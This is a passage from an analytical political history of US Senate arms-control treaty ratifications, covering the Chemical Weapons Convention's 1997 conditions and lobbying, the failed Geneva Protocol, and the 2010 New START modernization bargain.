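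Clinton seems very unlikely to have approved the plan that afternoon if the treaty had not been at stake. There may have been no explicit agreement, though, and the administration may have seen some merit in the plan, which went further than Helms's own bill.

In return, Helms gave up his power to stop the vote. Scheduling it required unanimous consent, so any senator could have objected. He still argued against the treaty to the end and voted no. An aide to Albright said the arrangement allowed him "to lose with dignity". Clinton's concession to Helms won over nobody by itself, unlike the endorsement Sam Nunn had offered Jimmy Carter, which might have brought other votes with it. Clinton still had to find 22 Republican votes to add to the 45 Democrats.

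Republicans also got a bill, promoted by Kyl, that made it a crime to possess or use chemical and biological weapons. The Senate passed it by 53 to 44 on 17 April. The bill applied only inside the United States, so it could not eliminate any foreign weapons. But senators who voted against the treaty could cite it as proof that they had acted against chemical weapons, and those who favored the treaty could support both without annoying the Republican leadership, which had sponsored the bill. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, complained in the Congressional Record (1997) that the final text had appeared only that afternoon and that at least 90 senators had probably not read it.

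### The twenty-eight agreed conditions

The Senate adopted the agreed conditions as a single package on 23 April, according to the Congressional Record (1997). The table sorts them by purpose and gives their main requirements from the text the Senate approved. A challenge inspection is one that a country requests because it suspects another of cheating. The inspectorate is the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which the treaty created.

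| Purpose | Conditions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting companies | 9, 16, 18, 21, 23 | (9) The president certifies every year that limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate business. (16) If an inspectorate employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the employee loses legal immunity or the company is satisfied. The president has 270 days to obtain the waiver first. (18) No sample collected in the United States goes to a foreign laboratory. |
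| Search warrants | 28 | If the owner refuses consent, the government gets a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection and an administrative warrant for a routine one. |
| Money | 2, 3, 4, 14, 20, 22 | (2) Congress must authorise and appropriate every payment. (3) After the first year, the United States withholds half its contribution until the inspectorate has an independent oversight office. (22) The regular contribution is at most $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation. |
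| Secrets | 5 | Before sharing intelligence, officials remove anything that could reveal its source and determine that a leak would do "no more than minimal damage". The CIA director can waive this case by case. |
| Military freedom | 8, 11, 26 | (11) The Pentagon prepares American forces to fight despite chemical attack. (26) The president certifies that the treaty does not restrict tear gas in certain operations. |
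| The Senate's rights | 1, 6, 17, 24, 25 | (1) The president tells other parties that the Senate reserves the right to attach reservations. (6) Any amendment to the treaty goes to the Senate for consent. (25) The Senate intends to consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. |
| Compliance | 10, 13 | (10) The executive branch offers at least four briefings a year, and the president reports annually on compliance, country by country. (13) If a violation threatens American security, the president urgently seeks a challenge inspection. If it lasts more than a year, the president consults the Senate about staying in the treaty. |
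| Exports and foreign aid | 7, 15 | (7) The president certifies that the treaty does not weaken American export controls. (15) Certain countries, such as Iran and Cuba, get no American help under the treaty's assistance article except medical antidotes and treatment. |
| Other | 12, 19, 27 | These concern the Constitution, terrorism and how the United States destroys its own stockpile. |

The increase from Lugar's 18 conditions and declarations to 28 conditions exaggerates how much more Clinton conceded. The two lists overlap, and some of the 28 only state an opinion, including the finding that the treaty would not have prevented the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Others required things the administration could easily provide. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* notes that the chemicals covered by condition 9 are mostly weapons agents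 and their ingredients, with little commercial use. An explanation of the conditions printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) states that the administration was already prepared to make the certification required by condition 9 every year.

The same document labels eight of the first nine conditions with numbers from Helms's list. Helms therefore supplied much of the language that made the treaty acceptable to other Republicans. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) records that, after losing the vote, he took comfort that the treaty was "much less harmful than it would have been".

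Condition 7 was more demanding than it looks because it depended on other governments. It covered the Australia Group, an informal forum of 30 countries that coordinate their controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Before ratifying, Clinton had to certify that every member had confirmed, through senior officials, that these controls were compatible with the treaty and would continue. He certified this the day after the vote, so the administration must have obtained the assurances quickly or started collecting them beforehand. If he had not known in advance that he could meet the condition, it could easily have blocked ratification.

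### The tear gas compromise

The treaty forbids using riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare". Clinton's administration had at first read this as banning tear gas on the battlefield, including when rescuing downed pilots or driving back enemy troops hiding behind civilians. The Pentagon had doubts about that reading because soldiers in such cases might have to shoot instead.

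Condition 26 reversed it. It barred the president from weakening a 1975 order by Gerald Ford that let American forces use riot control agents defensively to save lives. It also required the president to certify that the treaty did not restrict their use, even against combatants, in three kinds of operation:

- peacetime operations in an area of conflict where the United States is not a party to the fighting;
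- peacekeeping in which the host country has agreed to the use of force;
- peacekeeping in which the United Nations Security Council has authorised force.

The drafters tried to keep condition 26 within the treaty by choosing operations that arguably aren't warfare. The Arms Control Association calls this a grey area and says other parties to the treaty might question it. If those parties' objection is correct, the condition changes an American obligation and is in effect a reservation, which the treaty prohibits for its main articles.

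Clinton spent most of 1993, when Democrats controlled the Senate, settling on the stricter reading, then gave it up in 1997 to get the treaty through a Republican Senate. If he had accepted Ford's policy at the start, the Senate might have voted in 1994 with fewer concessions, though the White House's lack of effort that year would still have been a problem.

### The five conditions the Senate removed

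The resolution reached the floor with five more conditions, numbered 29 to 33. The treaty's supporters had to remove each one by a separate simple-majority vote, and the Senate removed all five on 24 April. The Senate had only 45 Democrats, so supporters needed Republican votes each time. In the Congressional Record, Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, described what the five conditions required.

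| Condition | What it required | Why supporters objected |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | The United States could not join until Russia had ratified and met other requirements | Opponents of the treaty in the Russian parliament could have kept the United States out |
| 30 | The United States could not join until China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and others with chemical weapons programmes or links to terrorism had done so | The governments least willing to join would have decided when the United States could |
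| 31 | The United States would refuse all inspectors from countries such as Cuba, Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Other countries might have refused all American inspectors in return |
| 32 | The other parties had to delete Article X and amend Article XI before the United States could join | Any one party could veto the changes |
| 33 | The president had to certify high confidence that the United States could detect one metric ton of illicit chemical agent within a year | No available method of monitoring could meet this standard |

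Four of these five were killer conditions, because Clinton could not have met them by 29 April and probably could never have met some of them. The United States could have ratified with the fifth, Condition 31, and then turned inspectors away, since the treaty already let countries reject individual inspectors. Wellstone also counted only four killer conditions, although Clinton treated all five as unacceptable.

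Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, used the term "killer amendments" in the opposite sense, for amendments that would remove the last five conditions. He urged colleagues to reject them and said he would vote for the treaty with all 33 conditions. Those five conditions let a senator in his position support a ban on chemical weapons in principle without letting this treaty take effect. The separate votes on them gave such senators a record of trying to strengthen the treaty. Helms had reportedly insisted that those votes come before the final one.

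### The opponents' case

Helms told his committee that the treaty was "not global", "not verifiable" and "not constitutional". The first two complaints were the most serious. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Libya had not joined the treaty, and they were among the countries most likely to use chemical weapons against American troops. Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defence, testified that he would have supported a verifiable, global ban that eliminated the weapons of such countries.

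Satellites can count missile silos, but a ban on chemical weapons is harder to verify because a small plant or laboratory can make them. Condition 10 referred to the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor the treaty. Critics also argued that Bush had given away too much to get an agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* criticizes the United States for dropping its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections and giving up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

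A third worry was that the treaty could spread the technology it was meant to control. Article X covers help for members threatened by chemical attack, and Article XI covers trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Rumsfeld, Weinberger and James Schlesinger compared them to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Supporters replied that Article X let each country choose what help to give, and that Article I forbade helping anyone to acquire chemical weapons. Condition 15 limited what the United States would provide, but it could not control what other members gave to Iran.

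Edward Rowny, the general who had resigned from the SALT II delegation and fought that treaty, gave one of the best answers on verification. He accepted that chemical weapons were harder to monitor than missiles, but argued that American inspectors would have an opportunity to catch violators only if the United States joined.

The opponents were right that the treaty would miss some weapons and some governments, but they found it harder to explain what the United States would gain by staying out. The country was already committed to destroying its stockpile, and no senator proposed making nerve gas again, so rejecting the treaty would not have preserved an American chemical deterrent. Their best remaining argument was that a flawed ban would make the country careless about its defences. Condition 11 partly addressed this by requiring the Pentagon to prepare for chemical attack and the president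 to report to Congress every year on chemical and biological defences.

### Dole, Lott and the promise to withdraw

Clinton telephoned undecided Republicans in mid-April, and several told him they were waiting to see what Lott did. This partly conflicts with the idea that senators follow colleagues who are experts on defence. Lugar was the Senate's leading Republican expert on treaties and had been sending colleagues detailed arguments for this one for months, but Lott could protect them from conservative critics in a way that Lugar could not.

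Dole endorsed the treaty on 23 April, the day before the vote. Its text had not changed since he opposed it in September, and Iraq and Libya had still not joined. The 28 conditions gave him a respectable reason to change his mind. He was also no longer running against Clinton, which may have mattered as much.

Lott announced his support only on the night of the vote, after Clinton sent him a letter. He told the Senate that the letter contained an "unprecedented" and "ironclad" commitment that Clinton would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if vital American security interests required it. Lott said that with that promise the country would be "marginally better off with than without" the treaty.

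The letter gave Clinton no new power, because the treaty already allowed a country to withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Like John F. Kennedy's 1963 letter on the test ban, it was outside the resolution of ratification and so did not bind later presidents. Its value was political, because it let Lott present his vote as the result of something he had obtained from Clinton personally. Lott had left most of the earlier bargaining to others.

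The treaty passed by 74 to 26, with 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. Krepon and colleagues think it would probably have failed without Lott's support. That is likely, because it would have failed if eight of those Republicans had voted no. But every other Republican leader voted no, as did the chairmen of the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees.

The theory of the ratification premium does not fit this case well. If senators judge a treaty's safety mainly by who signed it, Bush's signature should have reassured Republicans, and Clinton should have had to concede much less. Some conservatives distrusted Bush's terms too, and others may have doubted that Clinton would enforce them. But Clinton made the biggest concession, the reorganisation, because Helms controlled the committee, and it had nothing to do with whether the treaty was safe.

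### Which conditions weakened the treaty

Most of the conditions gave American officials more work without changing what inspectors could do, and Krepon and colleagues acknowledge that some usefully clarified the treaty. They are more critical of condition 13, which requires the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently if there is persuasive evidence of a threatening violation. A president might prefer to try quiet diplomacy first, but the condition makes no exception for talks that are going well.

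The financial conditions could hurt the United States more than they hurt the inspectorate. A country that falls more than two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote. The treaty makes an exception for countries that cannot help missing payments, so the Senate declared in condition 20 that money withheld by Congress is beyond the executive branch's control. The Arms Control Association doubts that this solves the problem. The inspectorate would have to accept the argument, and it might not sympathize with a government that had chosen not to pay.

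The warrant requirement is easier to defend. Opponents had warned that foreign inspectors would search American businesses in violation of the Constitution, and a warrant is the usual protection against that. But a challenge inspection is meant for cases of suspicion, and a judge could decide that the evidence fell short of probable cause. The United States would then have to choose between its own law and its obligation to let inspectors in. Even with this requirement, the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* still argued that the treaty undermined protection against unreasonable searches.

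The ban on sending samples abroad weakened inspections more than any other condition. Chemical analysis can reveal what a plant has been making even after its operators have cleaned up, and an outside laboratory gives other governments a result they can trust. If a country suspected of cheating can keep every sample at home, inspectors have to rely on the equipment they bring or on laboratories inside that country. The treaty already had rules to protect confidential information in samples, so American companies gained relatively little from the ban.

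In July 1997, three months after the vote, Krepon and colleagues predicted that China, Russia, Iran and others would probably follow the American example. Their prediction is not evidence that any country had done so, but the fear was reasonable because other governments had already copied Helms's clause on the supremacy of the US Constitution, which reappeared here as condition 12. A government with something to hide would have even more reason to copy a rule on samples.

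Republicans do not seem to have pressed hard for that rule. Krepon and colleagues trace it mainly to Clinton's National Security Council staff, who offered it before Republican staff had insisted on it.

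## Industry, veterans and citizens' groups in treaty campaigns

Chemical companies, retired generals and religious groups all campaigned over the Chemical Weapons Convention while Clinton and the Republicans were negotiating its 28 conditions. Groups like these can help a president in ways that bargaining can't. If a company that will have to admit inspectors says inspections are acceptable, senators have good reason to believe it. A senator from a conservative state can cite a general or a bishop when voters complain about a yes vote. Editorials and letters can also make it awkward for Senate leaders to keep delaying a vote. But opponents can organise too, and they need just over a third of the votes to block a treaty.

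### How the Geneva Protocol failed

In June 1925 the United States signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let countries keep making them. In 1922 the Senate had voted 72 to 0 for a treaty that dealt with submarines and included a very similar ban on gas. Calvin Coolidge's administration expected the same result and did almost nothing to prepare for the vote.

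The Senate did not debate the Geneva Protocol until December 1926, almost eighteen months after it was signed. Opponents therefore had much more time to organise than in 1922, when the Senate voted seven weeks after the signing. The online exhibit *U.S. Ratification Failure* describes how General Amos Fries, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, led the lobbying against the protocol. The service dated from the First World War, and peace threatened its future. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in it, and the society joined the campaign along with the chemical industry and veterans' organisations such as the American Legion.

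Opponents of the protocol, including veterans' organisations, argued that gas was more humane than other weapons. They often said that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3% of gas casualties, according to EBSCO. Those figures were a poor guide to what gas would do to civilians without masks, but it was hard for a senator to dismiss an argument from men who had faced gas in the trenches. The veterans' organisations may not have spoken for all their members. One Legion member who supported the protocol said he could win over 90% of any local post, but nobody tested this.

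The Foreign Relations Committee backed the protocol, but its supporters withdrew it after one day of floor debate because they expected to lose. NTI blames lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the industry, and suggests that the 1922 treaty may have done better because a senator had been on the delegation that negotiated it. Coolidge had also failed to enlist the War Department and the Navy, which were inclined to support the protocol and could have answered Fries. Because the Senate never voted, we can't count how many senators the campaign swayed. But the Senate had unanimously approved much the same ban less than five years earlier, so this is probably the best case for thinking that outside groups defeated a treaty.

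Harry Truman withdrew the 1925 Geneva Protocol from the Senate after the Second World War. Richard Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, and the American Chemical Society reversed its position that September. By then the main obstacle was the administration's view that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. In 1971 the protocol had 85 parties, including every NATO member except the United States, according to *Time*. The Senate consented after Gerald Ford's administration agreed to restrict the use of tear gas and herbicides, and Ford ratified the protocol in January 1975. The United States kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons if an enemy used them first. The protocol is still in force and had 146 parties by April 2025 (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025).

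### Why the chemical industry changed sides

The Geneva Protocol placed no requirements on chemical companies, while the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention subjected them to inspections and paperwork. The industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, still lobbied hard for the convention.

One reason is that the industry had helped write and test the inspection rules, so it knew what they would involve. Another is that companies would lose trade if the United States stayed out. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright put the potential loss at $600 million a year, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy. That was a small fraction of the industry's sales, so trade is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

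The chemical industry's reputation probably mattered as well. In the 1960s the industry was still lobbying against the Geneva Protocol. It later faced lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, and in 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1990 chemical companies refused to sell the army an ingredient for a new nerve gas weapon. Supporting a worldwide ban was another way for the industry to distance itself from poison gas.

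The industry was especially useful in answering claims about its own costs. Jesse Helms gave Republican colleagues a huge stack of forms that he said companies would have to fill out. Industry representatives then showed senators the much shorter forms they had helped the government design. The Heritage Foundation cited a government estimate of 2.9 to 9 hours of paperwork for each chemical. That much paperwork would hardly trouble a large manufacturer, though it might be a nuisance for a small one.

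Opponents therefore concentrated on small firms. The National Federation of Independent Businesses, which represented more than 600,000 of them, had written in September 1996 of its "serious concern" about new regulations, and opponents presented this as opposition to the treaty. The federation replied in 1997 that the opponents were "one hundred percent incorrect" and that it no longer expected the treaty to affect its members. Krepon and colleagues report that senators who weren't following closely still believed the federation opposed the treaty.

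Krepon and colleagues conclude that the industry kept critics from scaring more senators into voting no. That is plausible, but the industry had also supported the treaty in 1996, when Republican staff began refusing to meet its lobbyists and the White House had to call off the vote. Industry support was therefore not enough, although the treaty might have failed without it. Parachini (1997) warned in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had no comparable backer, and the Senate rejected that treaty two years later.

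### Did the 1997 campaign change votes?

Parachini also wrote the fullest account of the citizens' campaign, in Krepon and colleagues' collection. He had led the Poison Gas Task Force, a coalition of more than twenty groups that supported the treaty, so he was assessing his own work.

The task force commissioned a poll from two firms, one with Democratic and one with Republican clients. It found that 84% of 1,000 adults supported a treaty banning chemical weapons. Conservative Republicans said by two to one that they would prefer a Senate candidate who favoured such a treaty. Opponents answered with a poll of 900 people that showed disapproval of the convention. The two results may not conflict, since the Heritage Foundation accepted that most people favour ending the threat of chemical weapons but said support fell sharply when they heard what the treaty might cost businesses.

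The campaign also did well in the press, where Parachini counted 171 editorials in favour of the treaty and 17 against. Supporters sent Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, thirteen favourable editorials from eight newspapers in his state and told him that no Florida paper had opposed the treaty, but he voted against it.

By Parachini's count, 10 of the 16 Republicans whose seats were up in 1998 voted no. That is 63%, compared with 41% of the other Republicans (16 of 39). He nevertheless thought that senators facing re-election that year were particularly likely to notice public opinion. The 16 may have come from more conservative states, or worried more about Republican primary voters than about the public as a whole. Conservative groups tried to make the vote a test of party loyalty. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) asked, "Did we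 elect a Republican Senate last November or didn't we?" After Trent Lott voted yes, the same group issued buttons reading "Lott for Sale".

Some evidence on the other side comes from an opponent, the Heritage Foundation, which listed the reasons undecided senators gave for leaning towards yes. One was the fear that critics would say they were "in favor of poison gas". Helms reportedly dropped some of his demands because of the poll. However, the foundation also found that undecided senators thought their constituents didn't care about the treaty, so they may have feared commentators in Washington more than voters at home.

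Some senators made up their minds late. Shortly before the vote, the White House counted eight Republicans as firmly in favour and eleven as leaning that way. Since 29 Republicans voted yes, at least ten must have come from outside those two groups. But Bob Dole's endorsement, Clinton's letter to Lott and the removal of the five unacceptable conditions all came in the last two days. The campaign had been running for months by then, and nobody can separate its effect from that of these late events.

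The influence of Edward Rowny, a retired officer, is the easiest to trace. He signed a letter against the treaty in September 1996 but later changed his mind. Joseph Biden told the Senate that Rowny ran into Dole in a hotel coffee shop and pressed him to reconsider. Dole agreed to a White House briefing and then endorsed the treaty. Two of the 17 retired commanders who backed it in April 1997 had also signed the 1996 letter. A business group had recruited many of the 17, and Krepon and colleagues say the views of military leaders helped persuade several senators.

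The campaign may have done more to bring about a vote than to win it. In early March some of Clinton's advisers still doubted that the treaty was worth his time, and Parachini credits the poll and editorials with helping to change their minds. Staff on the Judiciary Committee said a letter from legal experts dissuaded Helms from holding more hearings on whether the treaty was constitutional. Activists planned a rally at the Capitol for 18 March, with more than a hundred people in gas masks, while Democrats threatened to hold up other business. Two days later Lott said he intended to bring up the treaty after the Easter recess. But he set a date only as part of the State Department deal, which explains the timing better than the rally does.

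### Former officials on SALT II and New START

Both sides also organised campaigns during the 1979 debate over SALT II. The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and other hawks formed in 1976, supplied much of the expert case against the treaty. Its best-known critic, Paul Nitze, had helped negotiate SALT I, so supporters could not easily dismiss him as uninformed. The film *The SALT Syndrome* presented the case against the treaty on television. Supporters formed a coalition called Americans for SALT.

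The Senate never voted on SALT II, so there are no final votes to compare with what senators said before the campaigns. Sam Nunn complained about neglected defences, as the committee did, but he could easily have reached that view on his own. In 1997 the Heritage Foundation reassured senators that those who opposed SALT II had not suffered politically. This was weak evidence about the risks of voting no, since none of them had actually had to vote against the treaty.

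In 2010 the former officials mostly supported New START. The treaty's supporters bought a full-page advertisement in Politico listing prominent national security experts from the previous two decades who endorsed it. Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, who had both served Republican presidents, testified in favour. So did James Schlesinger, who called ratification "obligatory" for the United States. His support should have been especially persuasive, since he had opposed both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban. The American Catholic bishops also supported the treaty, and NATO leaders called for its early ratification at their November summit.

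*Stopping New START?* (Penketh, 2010) reported that many Republicans remained publicly sceptical despite the testimony. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, said he was boycotting the Foreign Relations Committee's hearings until it called a witness who opposed ratification. When Richard Lugar put the advertisement into the record, he half-joked that it did not mean "every Senator would come to the same conclusions".

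Penketh suspected that some senators were worried about the coming elections, and pointed to the conservative challenger John McCain faced in Arizona. But McCain won his primary in August and still voted against New START in December, so the challenge can't fully explain his vote. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty. The endorsements may have made that easier, but by then Barack Obama had also promised large sums for nuclear weapons.

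### The disability treaty

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, though not an arms treaty, is a useful test of what broad support can achieve. Major veterans' organisations backed it, and Dole, who had been badly wounded in the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair for the vote. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five short of the 66 votes needed. Every Democrat and independent voted for the treaty, but only eight Republicans did.

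Taylor (2019), in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, attributes the defeat to a late campaign by outside groups, chiefly a homeschooling association. The groups argued that the treaty would interfere with parents' right to teach their children at home. Taylor, who joined the Foreign Relations Committee's staff soon afterwards and worked in support of the treaty, says it would not have. But several Republicans who had signalled support changed their minds at the last minute.

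This is better evidence that a campaign changed votes than anything from 1997, because senators turned against the treaty even though its text had not changed. It also suggests that a small group can defeat a larger coalition if its members care more about the issue. A senator who disappointed the homeschoolers could expect them to remember it at the next primary, while few of the treaty's supporters were likely to vote on this issue alone. The leader of the homeschooling campaign called the treaty an "ideal 'wedge issue'" for future elections.

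The committee tried again in the next Congress. It heard thirteen witnesses and drafted three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations to answer the objections. Taylor says this settled the homeschooling question, but opponents raised other arguments and the treaty could not get enough votes on the floor. Homeschooling was perhaps never the real objection for some senators, in which case no wording on it could have won them back.

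Taylor and her colleagues had more success with treaties that nobody was campaigning about. From 2013 to 2018 the Senate unanimously approved seventeen of these treaties, on subjects such as extradition and fishing, and the staff did all they could to keep outside groups from noticing them.

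## New START in 2010: votes bought with a modernization plan

New START capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 but did not limit how either side built, tested or repaired them. Even so, much of the Senate bargaining was about the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010), calls the committee's study of these facilities "an unusual departure".

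### From the 2009 law to the November offer

Congress linked the treaty to the nuclear weapons complex before the treaty existed. Section 1251 of the defence law for 2010, passed in 2009, required the president to produce a ten-year plan, with costs, for maintaining the warheads, modernizing the complex and keeping up the missiles, submarines and bombers. This plan, the section 1251 report, was due within 30 days of the president submitting a successor to START. In December 2009, 41 senators wrote to Barack Obama that a modernization programme should begin "in earnest in your 2011 budget", according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010). Since 34 senators can block a treaty, Obama knew four months before signing New START that he would probably need such a programme to get it through the Senate.

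On 13 May 2010 Obama sent the Senate the treaty and the plan, which provided $80 billion over ten years for warheads and the weapons complex. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the plan also outlined $100 billion in other spending, which senators described as money for missiles, submarines and bombers. Most of the $80 billion was not new. The committee reported that, after inflation, the plan exceeded ten years of spending at the 2010 level by about $9 billion, or 14%. John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, complained that just keeping the complex running would take $70 billion. The rest had to cover a plutonium facility at Los Alamos and a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, two new buildings that together could cost more than $10 billion.

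On 4 August Jon Kyl of Arizona told reporters that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than Obama had pledged. He denied setting a price for his support, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). He also wanted Congress to appropriate extra funds, which would be hard to do by the end of the year.

On 15 September Vice President Joe Biden promised the committee an updated plan that autumn. The next day the committee approved the treaty by 14 to 4, using a resolution that Richard Lugar had offered. Lugar, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia were the only Republicans to vote for it.

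The administration delivered the update on 17 November, two weeks after Republicans gained six Senate seats. It added $4.1 billion over five years and raised the ten-year total to about $85 billion, which gave Kyl roughly half of the largest increase he had asked for. He still opposed voting on the treaty in 2010 when he stated his position that month. He later told the Senate that a quarter of the new money would go to unfunded pensions. The update also delayed the two buildings to 2023 and 2024, although he said the laboratories needed them by 2020 to extend the life of some warheads.

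### Why the outgoing Senate mattered

Waiting would have made the treaty harder to pass. In December 2010 the Senate had 58 Democrats and allied independents, so with everyone voting Obama needed nine Republicans. From January he would have 53 and need fourteen. (One of the six Republican gains, Mark Kirk's in Illinois, had already taken effect.)

Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty in December, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010). Three of them, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were about to leave the Senate. If the vote had been delayed until January, and the other ten and all 53 Democrats and independents had voted yes, the treaty would have had 63 votes, four short of the two-thirds needed. Obama would have had to find those four among new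 Republicans and the senators who voted no in December, and Kyl could have asked for much more.

Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, objected that the full Senate had spent over a year on earlier treaties of this size. Carl Levin replied that this Senate had followed the negotiations and held 20 hearings, and that the next one would not benefit from that work. He was exaggerating, because most senators were staying. A better reason to hurry was that American inspectors had been unable to visit Russian nuclear sites since the first START treaty expired in December 2009.

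### Finding other Republicans

The White House turned to Republicans who shared some of Kyl's concerns but were more willing to make a deal. Lugar already supported the treaty and was the only Republican to sign the motion to end debate. Several others wanted written commitments.

Susan Collins of Maine wrote to the secretaries of state and defence on 3 December. She welcomed the $4.1 billion but said that Russia's advantage in tactical, or short-range, nuclear weapons "must be resolved" before she could support the treaty, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010). Russia had about 3,800 of these weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and the United States had fewer than 500. She asked for a written plan to address the gap. The secretaries replied that they were committed to seeking reductions but that Russia would probably refuse to talk if New START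 failed. The administration gave up very little with this reply, and it gave Collins a reason to vote yes.

Obama could request the money but not guarantee it, because only Congress can appropriate funds. On 16 December, four senators on the Appropriations Committee asked him in a letter to request the full amount and promised to support it. They were the Democrats Daniel Inouye and Dianne Feinstein and the Republicans Thad Cochran and Lamar Alexander. Obama agreed on 20 December, and both Republicans voted for the treaty.

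Alexander said that cutting the arsenal without modernizing it would leave the country with "a collection of wet matches". He praised Kyl for taking up a cause that brought no facilities to Arizona, saying it was "not home cooking". Alexander and Corker's own state, Tennessee, did stand to gain, because the government planned to build the uranium plant there, though they may well have supported the spending anyway.

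The administration did not meet every local demand. Enzi and John Barrasso, whose state of Wyoming has a missile base, wanted Obama to certify that he would keep at least 450 land-based missiles. The treaty allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so this would have left at most 250 for submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The committee rejected the idea, and Enzi cited the lack of a firm number as one reason he voted no.

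### Obama's letter on missile defence

The treaty's preamble recognised an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons. When the two presidents signed it, Russia said the treaty would be viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. A senator noted on 16 December that Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, had called on the Senate to make clear that it was not restoring the Cold War link between the two kinds of weapons (Congressional Record, 2010).

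On 18 December Obama wrote to Senate leaders that neither the treaty's preamble nor its provisions limited American plans for missile defence, according to The Washington Times (2010). John F. Kennedy in 1963 and Bill Clinton in 1997 had also used letters to reassure senators, but theirs were not written into the resolution of ratification. Corker, McCain and Joe Lieberman, an independent, put the substance of Obama's letter into a condition of the resolution. It required him to certify that the United States would keep improving its missile defences, and to tell Russia so when the two countries exchanged instruments of ratification.

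This condition could not stop Russia from leaving the treaty, a limit acknowledged in its text. McCain co-sponsored the amendment and called it helpful, but he complained that the Russian parliament would not receive the condition, and he voted against the treaty.

### What the resolution required

The committee's resolution had 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations. The Senate added three new conditions and turned the declaration on tactical weapons into another, so the final resolution had 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. The table gives the main provisions.

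| Subject | The committee's version, September | Added by the full Senate, December |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons complex | Condition 9 commits the United States to at least the funding in the ten-year plan. If Congress provides less, the president has 60 days to report how to fix the shortfall and whether the treaty is still in the national interest. | Condition 13: the president certifies that he intends to speed up the design of the two new buildings and request full funding for them. |
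| Missiles, submarines and bombers | A declaration supports modernizing all three. | Condition 11: the president certifies that he intends to modernize or replace all three and maintain the rocket motor industry. |
| Missile defence | An understanding says the treaty bans only the conversion of launchers between offensive missiles and interceptors, and that Russia's statement is not binding. Condition 5 concerns data from missile defence tests. | Condition 14, from Corker, McCain and Lieberman. The understanding now adds that the preamble is not binding either. |
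| Tactical weapons | A declaration calls on the president to pursue an agreement with Russia. | Condition 12: the president certifies that he will seek talks within a year of the treaty taking effect. |
| Russian compliance | Conditions 1, 2, 4 and 10 require certifications that the United States can monitor the treaty, annual reports, and consultation with the Senate if Russia cheats or prepares to exceed the limits. | No major change |
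| Long-range non-nuclear weapons | Conditions 6 and 7 and an understanding protect American plans for them. | No major change |

The remaining understanding says that missiles launched from railway cars would count under the treaty. Several other provisions protect the Senate's role, including the 1988 rule that presidents cannot reinterpret a treaty on their own.

Most of the new conditions require the president to certify an intention, which he can do whether or not he succeeds. Kyl wanted a firmer commitment, and his amendment on the two buildings originally required Obama to certify that he would "accelerate" their design and request "advanced funding" (several years' money at once). John Kerry objected to making the treaty wait for promises that Congress might prevent the president from keeping. Under the version the Senate accepted, the president certifies that he will "accelerate to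 the extent possible" and request funding over several years only "as appropriate".

Kyl had also filed an understanding that failure to fund the plan would be grounds for leaving the treaty. It did not get into the resolution. It would have attached a penalty to breaking the funding promise, but it would also have let a later Congress create grounds for withdrawal by cutting the plan's budget.

### The amendments that would have reopened the talks

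By 20 December Republicans had offered 42 amendments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *42 GOP amendments offered to New START* (2010). Fourteen would have changed the treaty or its protocol, which would have let Russia ask for changes of its own. James Inhofe, for example, wanted to triple inspections from 18 a year to 54, which would also have tripled Russian visits to American bases. John Thune wanted to raise the limit on deployed missiles and bombers.

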